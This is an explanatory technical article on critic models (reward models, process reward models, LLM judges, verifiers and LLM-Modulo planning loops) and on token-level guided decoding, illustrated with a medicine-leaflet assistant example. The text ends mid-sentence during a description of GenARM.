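# Specialised critic models that guide and evaluate language model outputs

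## What critic models are and where they act

A critic is a model or program that assesses text generated by another model. That other model, the generator, is usually a general-purpose large language model. The critic is separate from it and often narrow. It may check only whether the cited documents support a claim, or whether one line of a proof follows from the line before. Some critics guide the generator while it is producing text. Others evaluate the finished text, and their assessment is used to select it, reject it, send it back for revision or measure its quality.

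Researchers use the terms "verifier", "reward model", "judge" and "critic" loosely, and their meanings overlap. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that many people use "verifier" and "reward model" for the same thing.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product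 of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

Suppose the text so far is "This mushroom is" and the only candidates for the next token are "edible", "poisonous" and "brown", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fact-checking critic then subtracts 2 from the logit of "edible", the probabilities become 21%, 58% and 21%. The critic changes the logits after the generator has produced them and leaves the generator itself unchanged.

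Two features of this procedure matter for critics. First, tokens are drawn at random, so the same prompt yields different texts on different runs, and a critic can choose among them. Second, each drawn token becomes part of the input for everything after it, so if "edible" comes up, the next sentence may well be a recipe.

The generator in the mushroom example was a frozen model. A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts, and in a frozen model they stay fixed while training changes some other part of the system. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining is expensive and that developers may have to repeat it for each application, user population or change in safety requirements. Sometimes developers can't retrain the generator because the company that owns it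 does not release the parameters. A frozen model's output can still change a great deal. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that improve in use by updating the model's state from systems that improve by spending more computation on search or verification. A critic paired with a frozen generator belongs to the second group.

### Kinds of critic

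A **reward model** takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To build one, engineers usually take a language model, remove the part that predicts tokens and put in its place a small layer that outputs a score. They train it on comparisons, in which people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Most reward models rest on a formula from the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

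P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.82, meaning that people would be predicted to pick A about 82 times in 100. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people picked. This penalty is 0.20 if they picked A and 1.70 if they picked B.

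As Lambert notes, only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 0.82. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and because people compared only answers to the same prompt, nothing in the formula ties the scores for one prompt to those for another. A reward model of this kind can rank candidates without calibration, but rejecting every answer below a fixed score requires calibrating the threshold separately.

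The outcome reward model, a closely related type, learns from individual answers labelled correct or incorrect, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. It estimates the probability that an answer is correct.

A **process reward model** scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents these models as a remedy for outcome reward models, which judge only final answers. If two mistakes in a solution cancel out, the final answer is right, so a good outcome reward model should score the solution highly, but a good process reward model should mark down the two bad steps.

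A **judge** is a language model that is given instructions for assessing a finished output, and it often gives written reasons for its verdict. It may not need special training. One well-known prompt, which Lambert reproduces from a test of chat models, has the judge compare two replies, briefly explain the comparison, ignore their order and length, and end with a code for the winner or a tie. Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria.

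A **critique-writing model** gives written feedback that names a fault or suggests what to do next. Its output need not include a score.

Evidence is mixed on whether critics judge better when they write out their reasoning first. Liu and colleagues report that critics that do so typically beat score-only critics built from the same base model in some reasoning tasks, particularly at picking the best of several answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that they generalise better to unfamiliar data and provide a rationale. But Lambert finds that they tend to score below existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. These findings can all be true, because benchmarks of general preferences differ from sets of maths problems, and comparisons of existing models don't hold the base model constant. Writing out reasoning also takes longer than giving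 only a score.

In practice, these kinds overlap. The critic in *ExecuCritic* (2026), a system for writing code, writes a short critique and then a verdict token. Its score is the probability of "pass" against "fail" at that token. Other critics involve no learning, such as a set of unit tests that runs a program and reports pass or fail. Unit tests are very good critics where they apply, but they need a task with a checkable answer and usually give no verdict until the end.

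### Five places to intervene

A critic can act on each token, each step, a draft, the finished output, or the generator's training. Where it acts affects what it must be able to do and how much can still be changed.

| Where the critic acts | What it must supply | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Each token | A score for every plausible next token, from an unfinished text; access to the generator's token probabilities | The next token and everything after it |
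| Each step | A reliable score at each step boundary | Which partial solutions the system extends and which it drops |
| A draft, through written advice | Words that locate a fault clearly enough for the generator to repair it | Any part of the draft, if the generator acts on the advice |
| The finished output | A score, a ranking or a pass/fail verdict | Which existing text the user receives, if any; the wording stays |
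| Training, as a reward | Scores for very many outputs, which must stay meaningful as the generator adapts to them | The generator's parameters, and so all its later outputs |

Token-level guidance requires the most scoring of these methods. The usual rule multiplies the generator's probability for a token by e^(w·r), where r is the critic's score for the text with that token added and w sets the critic's influence. A simple implementation that scores the twenty most likely tokens at every position of a 500-token answer needs 10,000 scores, while choosing among eight finished answers needs only eight.

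A critic that acts earlier in generation can change more of the reply, but its scores are based on worse information because the text is unfinished. A reward model trained on complete answers has had little exposure to text that stops mid-sentence. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) attributes misaligned responses to this problem, finding that reward models that agree well with human preferences on whole answers score partial ones inaccurately. The right adjustment to a token also depends on all the ways the text might continue from it. Chittepu and colleagues observe that no practical method can sum over all of these, so token-level methods approximate. In their experiments on keeping replies both helpful and harmless, selecting among finished replies worked best among the methods that leave the generator frozen.

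Step-level critics score units of intermediate size that make some sense by themselves, and a search procedure can abandon a bad line of reasoning before generating the rest of it. The effect of written advice, unlike that of a score, depends on the generator as much as on the critic, because the generator has to use the advice to repair its output.

Training is the only place where the generator's parameters change. The generator produces answers, the critic scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The generator can then run without the critic, but it will have adapted to the critic's errors as well as its accurate scores.

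A single critic can fill several of these positions. The critic in *ExecuCritic* supplies part of the signal that trains the code-writing model. After training, it ranks candidate programs so the system only has to execute the top few. If every candidate fails, the code-writing model uses the critic's written critiques to try again.

### Best-of-n and pass@n

The simplest way to use a critic on finished outputs is best-of-n, which samples n complete answers and keeps the one the critic scores highest. A related measure, pass@n, uses no critic and is the share of tasks for which at least one of n sampled answers is correct.

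Take the question "What is 17 × 24?" and three sampled answers:

- 398, which the critic scores at 1.4
- 408, which the critic scores at 1.1
- 418, which the critic scores at 0.2

The correct answer is 408, so this task counts as a success for pass@3. Best-of-3 fails because the critic selected 398, even though the generator had also produced 408. If all three answers had been wrong, no critic could have selected a correct one. For this reason, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls the generator's ability to produce good candidates a fundamental limit on sampling methods.

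Pass@n is the ceiling on what best-of-n can achieve, and the accuracy of a random pick is the natural baseline. Suppose each sample has an independent 30% chance of being correct. A random pick is right 30% of the time, while pass@3 is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so a perfect critic would gain 36 points. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which reduces the possible gain. If the generator has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, a random pick still scores 30%, but pass@3 is only about 47%. Reports of a gain from best-of-n should therefore include both pass@n and the accuracy of a random pick.

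A critic also has to outperform majority voting, which takes less compute and simply samples many answers and returns the most common one. Liu and colleagues note that voting may fail when the generator is more likely to produce a wrong answer than the right one, whereas a good critic can pick out a correct answer however rare it is. They also cite Brown and colleagues, who found that the chance of getting at least one correct answer kept growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. That growth is of little use unless the critic can identify the correct answer.

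### How this differs from a mixture of experts

A group of specialised critic models is different from a mixture-of-experts network, in which some layers of a single language model contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The router and experts learn together to predict the next token. Nobody assigns an expert to safety or arithmetic, and each expert outputs internal numbers that have no meaning outside the model.

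A critic has its own training data and its own target, and its output can be used directly by a person or a program. Engineers can test it on its own, and they can replace it or switch it off without stopping the generator. A mixture-of-experts network can serve as the generator or as a critic.

### History

The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, so that each choice can be judged better or worse than expected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) places these methods among the major families of the field. Their critics are used during training, but between 2019 and 2023 researchers also used small auxiliary models to guide language models as they generated text. PPLM used a classifier to adjust the generator's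 internal representations, and GeDi used a small language model to rate every possible next token. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered a large model with two small ones, one trained on desirable text and the other on undesirable text, and CriticControl (2023) applied the actor-critic idea to a frozen language model. The approach is still in use. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies a large model's token probabilities by those of a small reward model, raised to a power.

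Critics of finished work come from a second line of research. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor on human comparisons of behaviour in Atari games, and by 2019 researchers were applying the method to language models. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers to pick correct solutions to school maths problems. Critics that write feedback came next, including those of Saunders and colleagues in 2022, Shepherd in 2023, and the bug-finding CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a training loop in which an attacker writes difficult queries, a learner answers them and a separate critic explains what is wrong with the answers. *Critique-RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train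 a separate critique model both to tell good answers from bad and to give helpful advice. By late 2026 critics were often judging a coding agent's whole run, and *SWE-Critix* (2026) sorts the critics for that job into general models that work from a prompt and specially trained models.

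## Deciding which checks to separate from the generator

A separate critic takes computation, slows the answer down and makes mistakes of its own. It is worth adding only if it has something the generator lacks: a source document, a tool such as a calculator, different training data, a narrower question or an easier task. A second copy of the generator, given the same information and told to check the answer, can help only if checking the answer is easier than producing it.

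Suppose an assistant answers patients' questions about a medicine from the approved leaflet in its box. Its developers want to check whether the leaflet supports each statement in an answer, whether the answer leaves out a warning the patient needs, and whether an ordinary reader would understand it. A patient writes, "I take warfarin. How should I use this painkiller for my back?" and the assistant replies, "Take one or two tablets with food, up to eight a day." The reply is easy to understand, but the leaflet sets a limit of six a day and warns people on blood thinners, such as warfarin, to speak to a doctor first. A checker can find the wrong number by comparing the reply with the leaflet. The missing warning is harder to find because nothing in the reply shows that it should be there.

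### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a Sudoku means trying many possibilities, while checking a completed grid means reading its rows, columns and boxes. More generally, a program can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class called NP, but nobody knows a comparably fast way to solve the hardest ones. For language models in particular, *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that a verdict is usually a choice among very few tokens, such as "true" and "false", whereas the difficulty of writing an answer compounds with every token.

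Many answers are as hard to check as to produce, or harder. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work as adding them, fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it, and testing a newly proposed diet, which takes years. The essay also notes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a maths competition, and with good test cases a computer can check a program in seconds. This is probably the most useful point in the argument for critics, since developers prepare once and the critic then checks thousands of answers.

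Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, object to the argument from computer science that checking is easier than generating. That argument concerns algorithms, and a language model that retrieves something resembling its training text may not be running the easy checking algorithm. Their evidence includes graph colouring, which requires colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A few lines of code can check a colouring, but when Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to check colourings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Its overall accuracy was still 72%, because most of the colourings it saw were wrong.

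A critic that checks facts from memory has a different problem, because it needs much the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to give one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of tasks. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with questions of general or scientific knowledge. Giving the critic a document avoids this problem. The critic then doesn't have to know the maximum dose, only to judge whether a passage of the leaflet agrees with the sentence it is checking.

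Omissions are harder to check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses correct items or includes wrong ones. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged one word at a time, with larger models scoring higher, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list all the matching words at once. Having a model review the finished list helped little, because models noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

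Reasoning before answering nearly closed the gap for GPT-5.1 on a word-list task with a simple rule, but it did not reliably do so when models had to write tests for code, where no such rule was available. Deciding which warnings a patient needs looks more like writing tests, so a critic should not have to do it from scratch.

### When a model checks its own reasoning

Intrinsic self-correction is when a model revises its answer without new information. The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 74.7%. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options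 were often plausible, and asking the model to review its answer seems to have made it switch.

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used the true answers to decide when to stop revising, so revision could never spoil a correct answer. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% on the same maths problems. In another study, the review prompt spelled out requirements that the original prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the original prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A useful first step before building a critic is to write its criteria into the generator's prompt and see how much is left for the critic to do.

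Revision can hurt even when the model is fairly good at it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the effect as

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Say revision repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. A generator that starts at 60% gains 14 points, but one that starts at 95% loses almost a point, because it has so many right answers to spoil. At 95%, the recovery rate has to be 19 times the harm rate just to break even.

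Across 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Prompts and settings differed between models, so these counts are a rough guide. Revision also produced big gains, such as raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the maths problems from 17% to 43%, even though it changed 19% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones.

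Other recent results are more favourable. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often repaired them as they continued writing. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested revision on five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. One task was to find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but simple to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on this task and changed at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed up to 13% of a model's answers from right to wrong, and two of the five models ended up slightly worse.

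Current models can correct themselves when an answer is easy to check, though results are uneven elsewhere, so it is too strong to say that they cannot. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from checking, because Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a second, independent attempt.

A second pass also may not add much to a model that already checks its work. Lu and colleagues found phrases like "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from two older families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own finished answers, but were more useful for checking other families' work. The more a wrong solution resembled what the checker would have written, the more likely the checker was to accept it. If a critic has to be a general language model, this is a good reason to take it from a different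 family than the generator.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether such a checker helps. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Lu and colleagues propose measuring verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This is zero for the checker that accepts everything. Verifier gain predicted fairly well how much a system improved when the generator made up to ten attempts, stopping once the checker accepted an answer.

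### LLM-Modulo

LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues propose in place of self-correction, is one of the most fully developed designs with separate critics. A language model proposes a plan and a bank of critics examines it. Hard critics, which are usually programs, check correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes or whether a trip stays within budget. For formal planning problems, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that steps through a plan using a model of what each action requires and changes. Soft critics, which can be language models, assess qualities such as style or fit with a user's preferences.

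Many critics need the plan in a special format, so a language model translates it. If the plan passes every hard critic, the system returns it. Otherwise, each critic that finds a problem sends back feedback, which may be a bare "try again", one fault, a full list of faults or a suggested repair. A controller combines the feedback into a single prompt, and the generator tries again until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

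In this design, people work only outside the loop. An expert helps build the domain model once, and the user fills in whatever is missing from each request. Nobody coaches the generator between attempts, because that would take too much time and a person who knows what a good plan looks like can steer the generator to it without noticing.

In Blocksworld, a standard test in which the planner restacks blocks into a required arrangement, the success rate reached 82% within 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, compared with about 34% for GPT-4 alone in a comparable test. The loop reached 70% in a logistics domain, but only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names for the actions and objects, because the generator rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

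*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) then tested the design on four kinds of scheduling, with up to ten rounds. GPT-4o improved from 8% to 24% on detailed travel itineraries, from 3% to 40% on routes between cities, from 49% to 60% on meeting friends around a city, and from 56% to 83% on finding a free slot in several calendars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved on all four, for example from 4% to 25% on the itineraries.

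Some evidence suggests that combining different kinds of critic works better than using any one kind alone. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) reports that when GPT-3.5 Turbo generated travel plans, 5% passed every test with all the critics switched on, compared with 2.8% with only the common-sense critics, 1.6% with only the critics for the user's hard constraints and 1.1% with only the format critic. These percentages are tiny, so the comparison rests on a handful of plans.

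A plan that passes the hard critics is guaranteed to be correct if the critics are sound, meaning that they never pass a plan that breaks a rule they check, and if together they cover every rule. When no plan passes, the system returns none, so the remaining 17% for GPT-4o on the calendar tasks were failures to answer, which are usually better than wrong answers. But Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' own marking code as critics, so the critics were certain to agree with the benchmarks' marking. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to turn a vague request into exact constraints and write the critics, and the guarantee does not cover mistakes made in either step. Writing the code may be the easier part, since GPT-4 Turbo produced critics that matched the originals after minor fixes.

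Stechly and colleagues, from the same research group, tested the parts of the loop separately to see how much of the improvement comes from the critics' feedback and how much from having a program that stops the loop at the right point. They used GPT-4 and 100 problems of each type. One type was Game of 24, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24.

| Task | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and names the first error | Program checks up to 15 fresh attempts, no feedback |
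|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Asking the same question repeatedly and using a sound program to pick out a correct answer kept most of the gain. Without the program, majority voting over 15 answers did little better than taking the first, so most of the gain in these tests came from the program. The exception is Blocksworld, where naming the first error scored 19 points higher than fresh attempts. Feedback can help when the generator can use it, but a developer who can write a sound program should do that before trying to improve the critic's explanations.

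### Choosing the kind of checker

Most checks on ordinary prose have no equivalent of VAL. The options differ in running cost, coverage, typical failures and the number of labelled examples they need.

| Kind of checker | Cost of each check | Coverage | Typical error | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or program | Almost nothing | Anything a developer can state exactly, such as doses, units and citations | Rejects correct but unusual wording; misses whatever the rule leaves out | None to build, some to test |
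| Small classifier | Low | One narrow question with a few fixed answers | Confident mistakes on text unlike its training data | Often thousands, though public data sets exist for common questions |
| Reward model | Low to moderate | Overall preferences that are hard to put into words | Favours surface features such as length; gives no reason | Many comparisons between answers |
| Prompted judge | Moderate to high | Almost anything a developer can describe | Has the same blind spots as a similar generator; changes its verdict with the wording of the prompt | None to start, a few hundred to test |
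| Trained critic | Moderate, after a costly start | A chosen family of faults, with explanations | Repeats the mistakes in its training labels | Often tens of thousands |

It makes sense to start with the kind of check that uses the fewest resources and could still do the job, and to move on only when tests show that it misses too much.

A check that takes little compute may still not be worth adding if the system around it uses many tokens. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that checks whether an answer's citations exist, whether its numbers come from the cited source, and whether its arithmetic and units are right. The program is part of a larger system that also plans its searches and can retry. The paper compares this system with a single call to the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 1,000 questions about financial reports. With a budget equivalent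 to 1,000 output tokens, the single call answered 18% correctly and the larger system almost none, because planning used up the budget. From 1,500 tokens upwards, the larger system led by three to five percentage points. At 1,500 tokens it could make only one attempt and no repairs, so the checker had no other answers to choose from and the lead must have come from planning. At larger budgets the checker probably contributed, but the experiment can't show how much.

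Labels are the main expense in training a critic, and developers increasingly get them from other models. For *RAG-Critic*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that 15 models had given to questions about retrieved documents. A larger model explained and tagged the errors, producing more than 4,000 error types. Human annotators only sorted 20 broad groups into seven headings at the end. This is far cheaper than having experts mark every answer, but errors the larger model misses never become training examples.

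### Three critics for the leaflet assistant

For factual support, a program should handle the numbers. It extracts doses, intervals and ages from the reply and compares them with a table that someone has prepared from the leaflet. This catches "eight a day" and takes almost no compute. A small classifier suits the other statements. It receives one sentence from the reply and the most relevant passages of the leaflet, and labels the sentence as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The generator probably has the leaflet in its prompt too, but the critic has a much narrower question to answer and was trained on exactly that question. Its weak point is the passage search, because a true statement looks unsupported if the search returns the wrong paragraph.

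The missing-warnings critic needs more preparation. Models did badly in Chen and colleagues' experiments when the task was to notice what was missing, so asking a judge "Is anything missing?" would run into the same problem. Instead, a pharmacist can go through the leaflet once and list each warning with the circumstances in which it applies. For each question, a program selects the warnings that always apply and those that the patient's details trigger, using a table of medicines to recognise warfarin as a blood thinner. A prompted judge then answers a separate yes/no question about whether the reply conveys each selected warning. Because the critic is given every warning it has to look for, it no longer has to notice an absence.

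The critic won't check for a warning that the pharmacist forgets to put on the list, so a second pharmacist should check the list against the leaflet. The critic also can't detect circumstances that the patient doesn't mention, such as a pregnancy, so the list has to state which warnings go into every reply.

Clarity needs a separate critic less than the other checks do. The generator already has all the information a clarity judge would have, so the developers should first use its prompt to ask for short sentences, no unexplained medical terms, and the dose before the details. A critic becomes worthwhile when it can use new information, such as patients' ratings or the results of comprehension tests. A program that measures sentence length is easy to run, but it will pass a confusing answer if the sentences are short. A prompted judge with criteria written for the specific question is a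 better start. For example, it could check whether the patient will know how many tablets to take and when.

Results from *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) support tailoring the criteria in this way. A language model wrote five criteria for each writing request, and the resulting scores agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for two methods with fixed criteria. To make scoring cheaper, Wu, Mei and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on 50,000 examples. The leaflet developers could do the same once they have enough traffic to justify it.

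Clarity is a soft check in LLM-Modulo's terms, so the clarity critic can trigger a rewrite but should not be able to approve a reply that another critic has rejected. The other two critics are only partly hard. The dose program can be sound for the numbers it recognises, but the classifier and the judge can both be wrong, so a reply that passes all three critics lacks the kind of guarantee that VAL gives a plan.

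## Steering the choice of each token

The leaflet assistant's three critics check a finished reply. Critics can also steer each token as the generator writes it. With several critics, the usual token-level rule becomes:

new probability = p × e^(β × V) / Z, where V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Here p is the generator's probability for a candidate token, and V₁, V₂ and so on are the values that the critics give to the text with that token added. The weights w₁ and w₂ set each critic's influence relative to the others, and β sets their combined influence relative to the generator. Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The rule amounts to adding β × V to each token's logit, much as the fact-checking critic in the mushroom example subtracted 2 from the logit of "edible".

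### Deriving and using the rule

Suppose the new probabilities, q, should favour tokens that the critics value without moving far from the generator's probabilities, p. One way to make this exact is to choose the q that maximises

sum of q × V − (1/β) × sum of q × log(q / p)

with both sums running over the vocabulary. The first sum is the average value of the chosen token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Multiplying everything by β and collecting the terms gives

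log Z − sum of q × log(q / q*), where q* = p × e^(β × V) / Z

Only the second part depends on q, and it is the divergence between q and q*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the best choice is q = q*, which is the rule.

When the patient on warfarin asks how to use the painkiller, the generator has three candidates for the first word of its reply. "Take" usually leads to "Take one or two tablets with food". "Speak" leads to advice to speak to a doctor before taking it, and "Because" leads to the same advice but gives the reason first. The calculation below uses invented numbers and β = 2.

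| First word | Generator's probability | Critics' value | e^(2 × value) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.60 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Speak | 0.30 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| Because | 0.10 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

"Speak" is now the most likely word, although "Because" has the higher value, since the generator's own probabilities still count. At β = 0, only those probabilities would count. At β = 20, "Because" would get 71% of the probability and "Take" almost none.

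The values in the table could combine two critics' scores for the three words: 0, 0.8 and 1.0 from a missing-warnings critic with a weight of 0.75, and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 from a clarity critic with a weight of 0.25. Swapping the weights changes the combined values to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and "Take" is again the most likely word, at 51%. A weighted sum lets clear wording make up for a missing warning, so it suits preferences better than requirements.

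There is nothing wrong with the word "Take". Its value is low because of the replies that tend to follow it, so the critic has to predict the quality of the finished text from its first few words. The ideal value can be written down. If r is the score of a finished reply, then

V = (1/β) × log(average of e^(β × r) over all the replies the generator might go on to write)

With this V, drawing one token at a time gives the same results as applying the rule to whole replies. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, the average covers about 10^470 possible endings. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate that average.

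### Two early designs

Liu and colleagues trained the two steering models in DExperts on online comments: an "expert" on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on 160,000 toxic ones. At each position, the system multiplies the generator's probability for a token by

(expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α

This is the common rule with α in place of β and the logarithm of the ratio in place of V. If the expert gives a word a probability of 2% and the anti-expert gives it 4%, the ratio is 0.5. With α = 2, the setting in the main tests, the word's probability falls to a quarter of its original value before rescaling.

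The main tests of DExperts used GPT-2 Large as the generator, with 10,000 harmless opening phrases and 25 short continuations of each. DExperts reduced the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 13%. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model and is usually lower for more fluent text, rose from 25 to 32. GeDi, an earlier method, reduced that chance to 22% but raised perplexity to 60. The toxicity scores came from a classifier, and such classifiers make many mistakes. However, human raters also judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent.

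DExperts roughly matched GeDi on toxicity with only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor.

*Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a critic to predict an outcome, whereas the ratio in DExperts measures how typical a word is of one kind of writing. In the paper's method, CriticControl, the frozen generator writes varied continuations, a reward model scores them, and the critic learns to predict the score from the unfinished text. The critic's predictions then change the token probabilities during writing. In tests of topic, sentiment and toxicity control, CriticControl's texts were more coherent and closer to the target than those of earlier methods, and human evaluators agreed. The method has the main parts of the later systems, but its critic needs a separate round of reinforcement learning.

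### Why reward models misjudge unfinished text

ARGS, a method from 2024, takes the simpler approach of using an ordinary reward model, trained on finished answers, to score each unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a reward model may give an unfinished text any score at all. The Bradley–Terry penalty contains only the scores of finished answers, so two reward models can fit the training data equally well but disagree about every prefix (the opening stretch of an answer). In the extreme case, a reward model gives every prefix a score of zero and awards the whole score at the last token, so its guidance would change nothing until the reply was over.

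A real network is unlikely to be that bad, because what it learns about finished texts partly carries over to similar prefixes, but its training doesn't ensure that it scores prefixes correctly.

Rashid and colleagues address this by training on prefixes too. They cut the preferred and rejected answers to the same length and label the preferred answer's prefix as the better one. This label can be wrong for a particular pair, since the better answer may have the worse opening. Over many pairs the errors average out, and with unlimited data the gap between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that the first will end up as the preferred answer. That probability reflects how the prefixes continue in the training data, and the generator may continue them differently. A value model trained on the generator's own continuations avoids this mismatch, but it must be retrained whenever the generator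 changes.

Training a reward model on prefixes worked better than scoring them with an ordinary reward model, as ARGS does. When GPT-2 Large summarised forum posts, the average reward, measured by a separate reward model, was −0.11 without guidance, 1.57 with ARGS, 2.2 with best-of-10 and 2.36 with the prefix-trained model. In general dialogue, with Llama-2-7B as the generator, the prefix-trained model beat ARGS only slightly (−0.88 against −0.97), and best-of-10 scored higher than both (0.17). GPT-4, used as a judge, chose best-of-10 in 53% of the dialogue comparisons and the prefix-trained model in 36%.

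Token-level guidance, however, saves the most computation when a small critic steers a large generator. The method runs the reward model on the ten most likely tokens at each position. With Llama-2-7B and a reward model about a twentieth of its size, this added 47% to the computation, whereas best-of-10 adds 900%. With GPT-2 Large, which is not much bigger than its reward model, the guidance added 430%.

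A second remedy scores each prefix by its best possible ending. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a reward model to do this by requiring a prefix's score to equal the highest score it can reach by adding one token. Training alternates between this condition and ordinary comparisons of finished answers. The resulting scores are optimistic. For example, "Take" could be the start of "Take no tablets until you have spoken to a doctor", so it would get a high score even if the generator almost never wrote that sentence. The method relies on the critic to keep steering towards the good ending at every later token.

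### Reward models that score every token at once

Another remedy builds the reward model as a language model. In Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, the reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that this second language model gives to its tokens:

r(answer) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + …

where each π depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Training uses the usual comparisons between finished answers and adjusts the model until preferred answers have the higher sum. Because every token contributes its own term, the model has a score ready at each position. A single run also gives scores for the whole vocabulary, so there is no need to try candidates one by one. The researchers call this an autoregressive reward model, and the rule becomes

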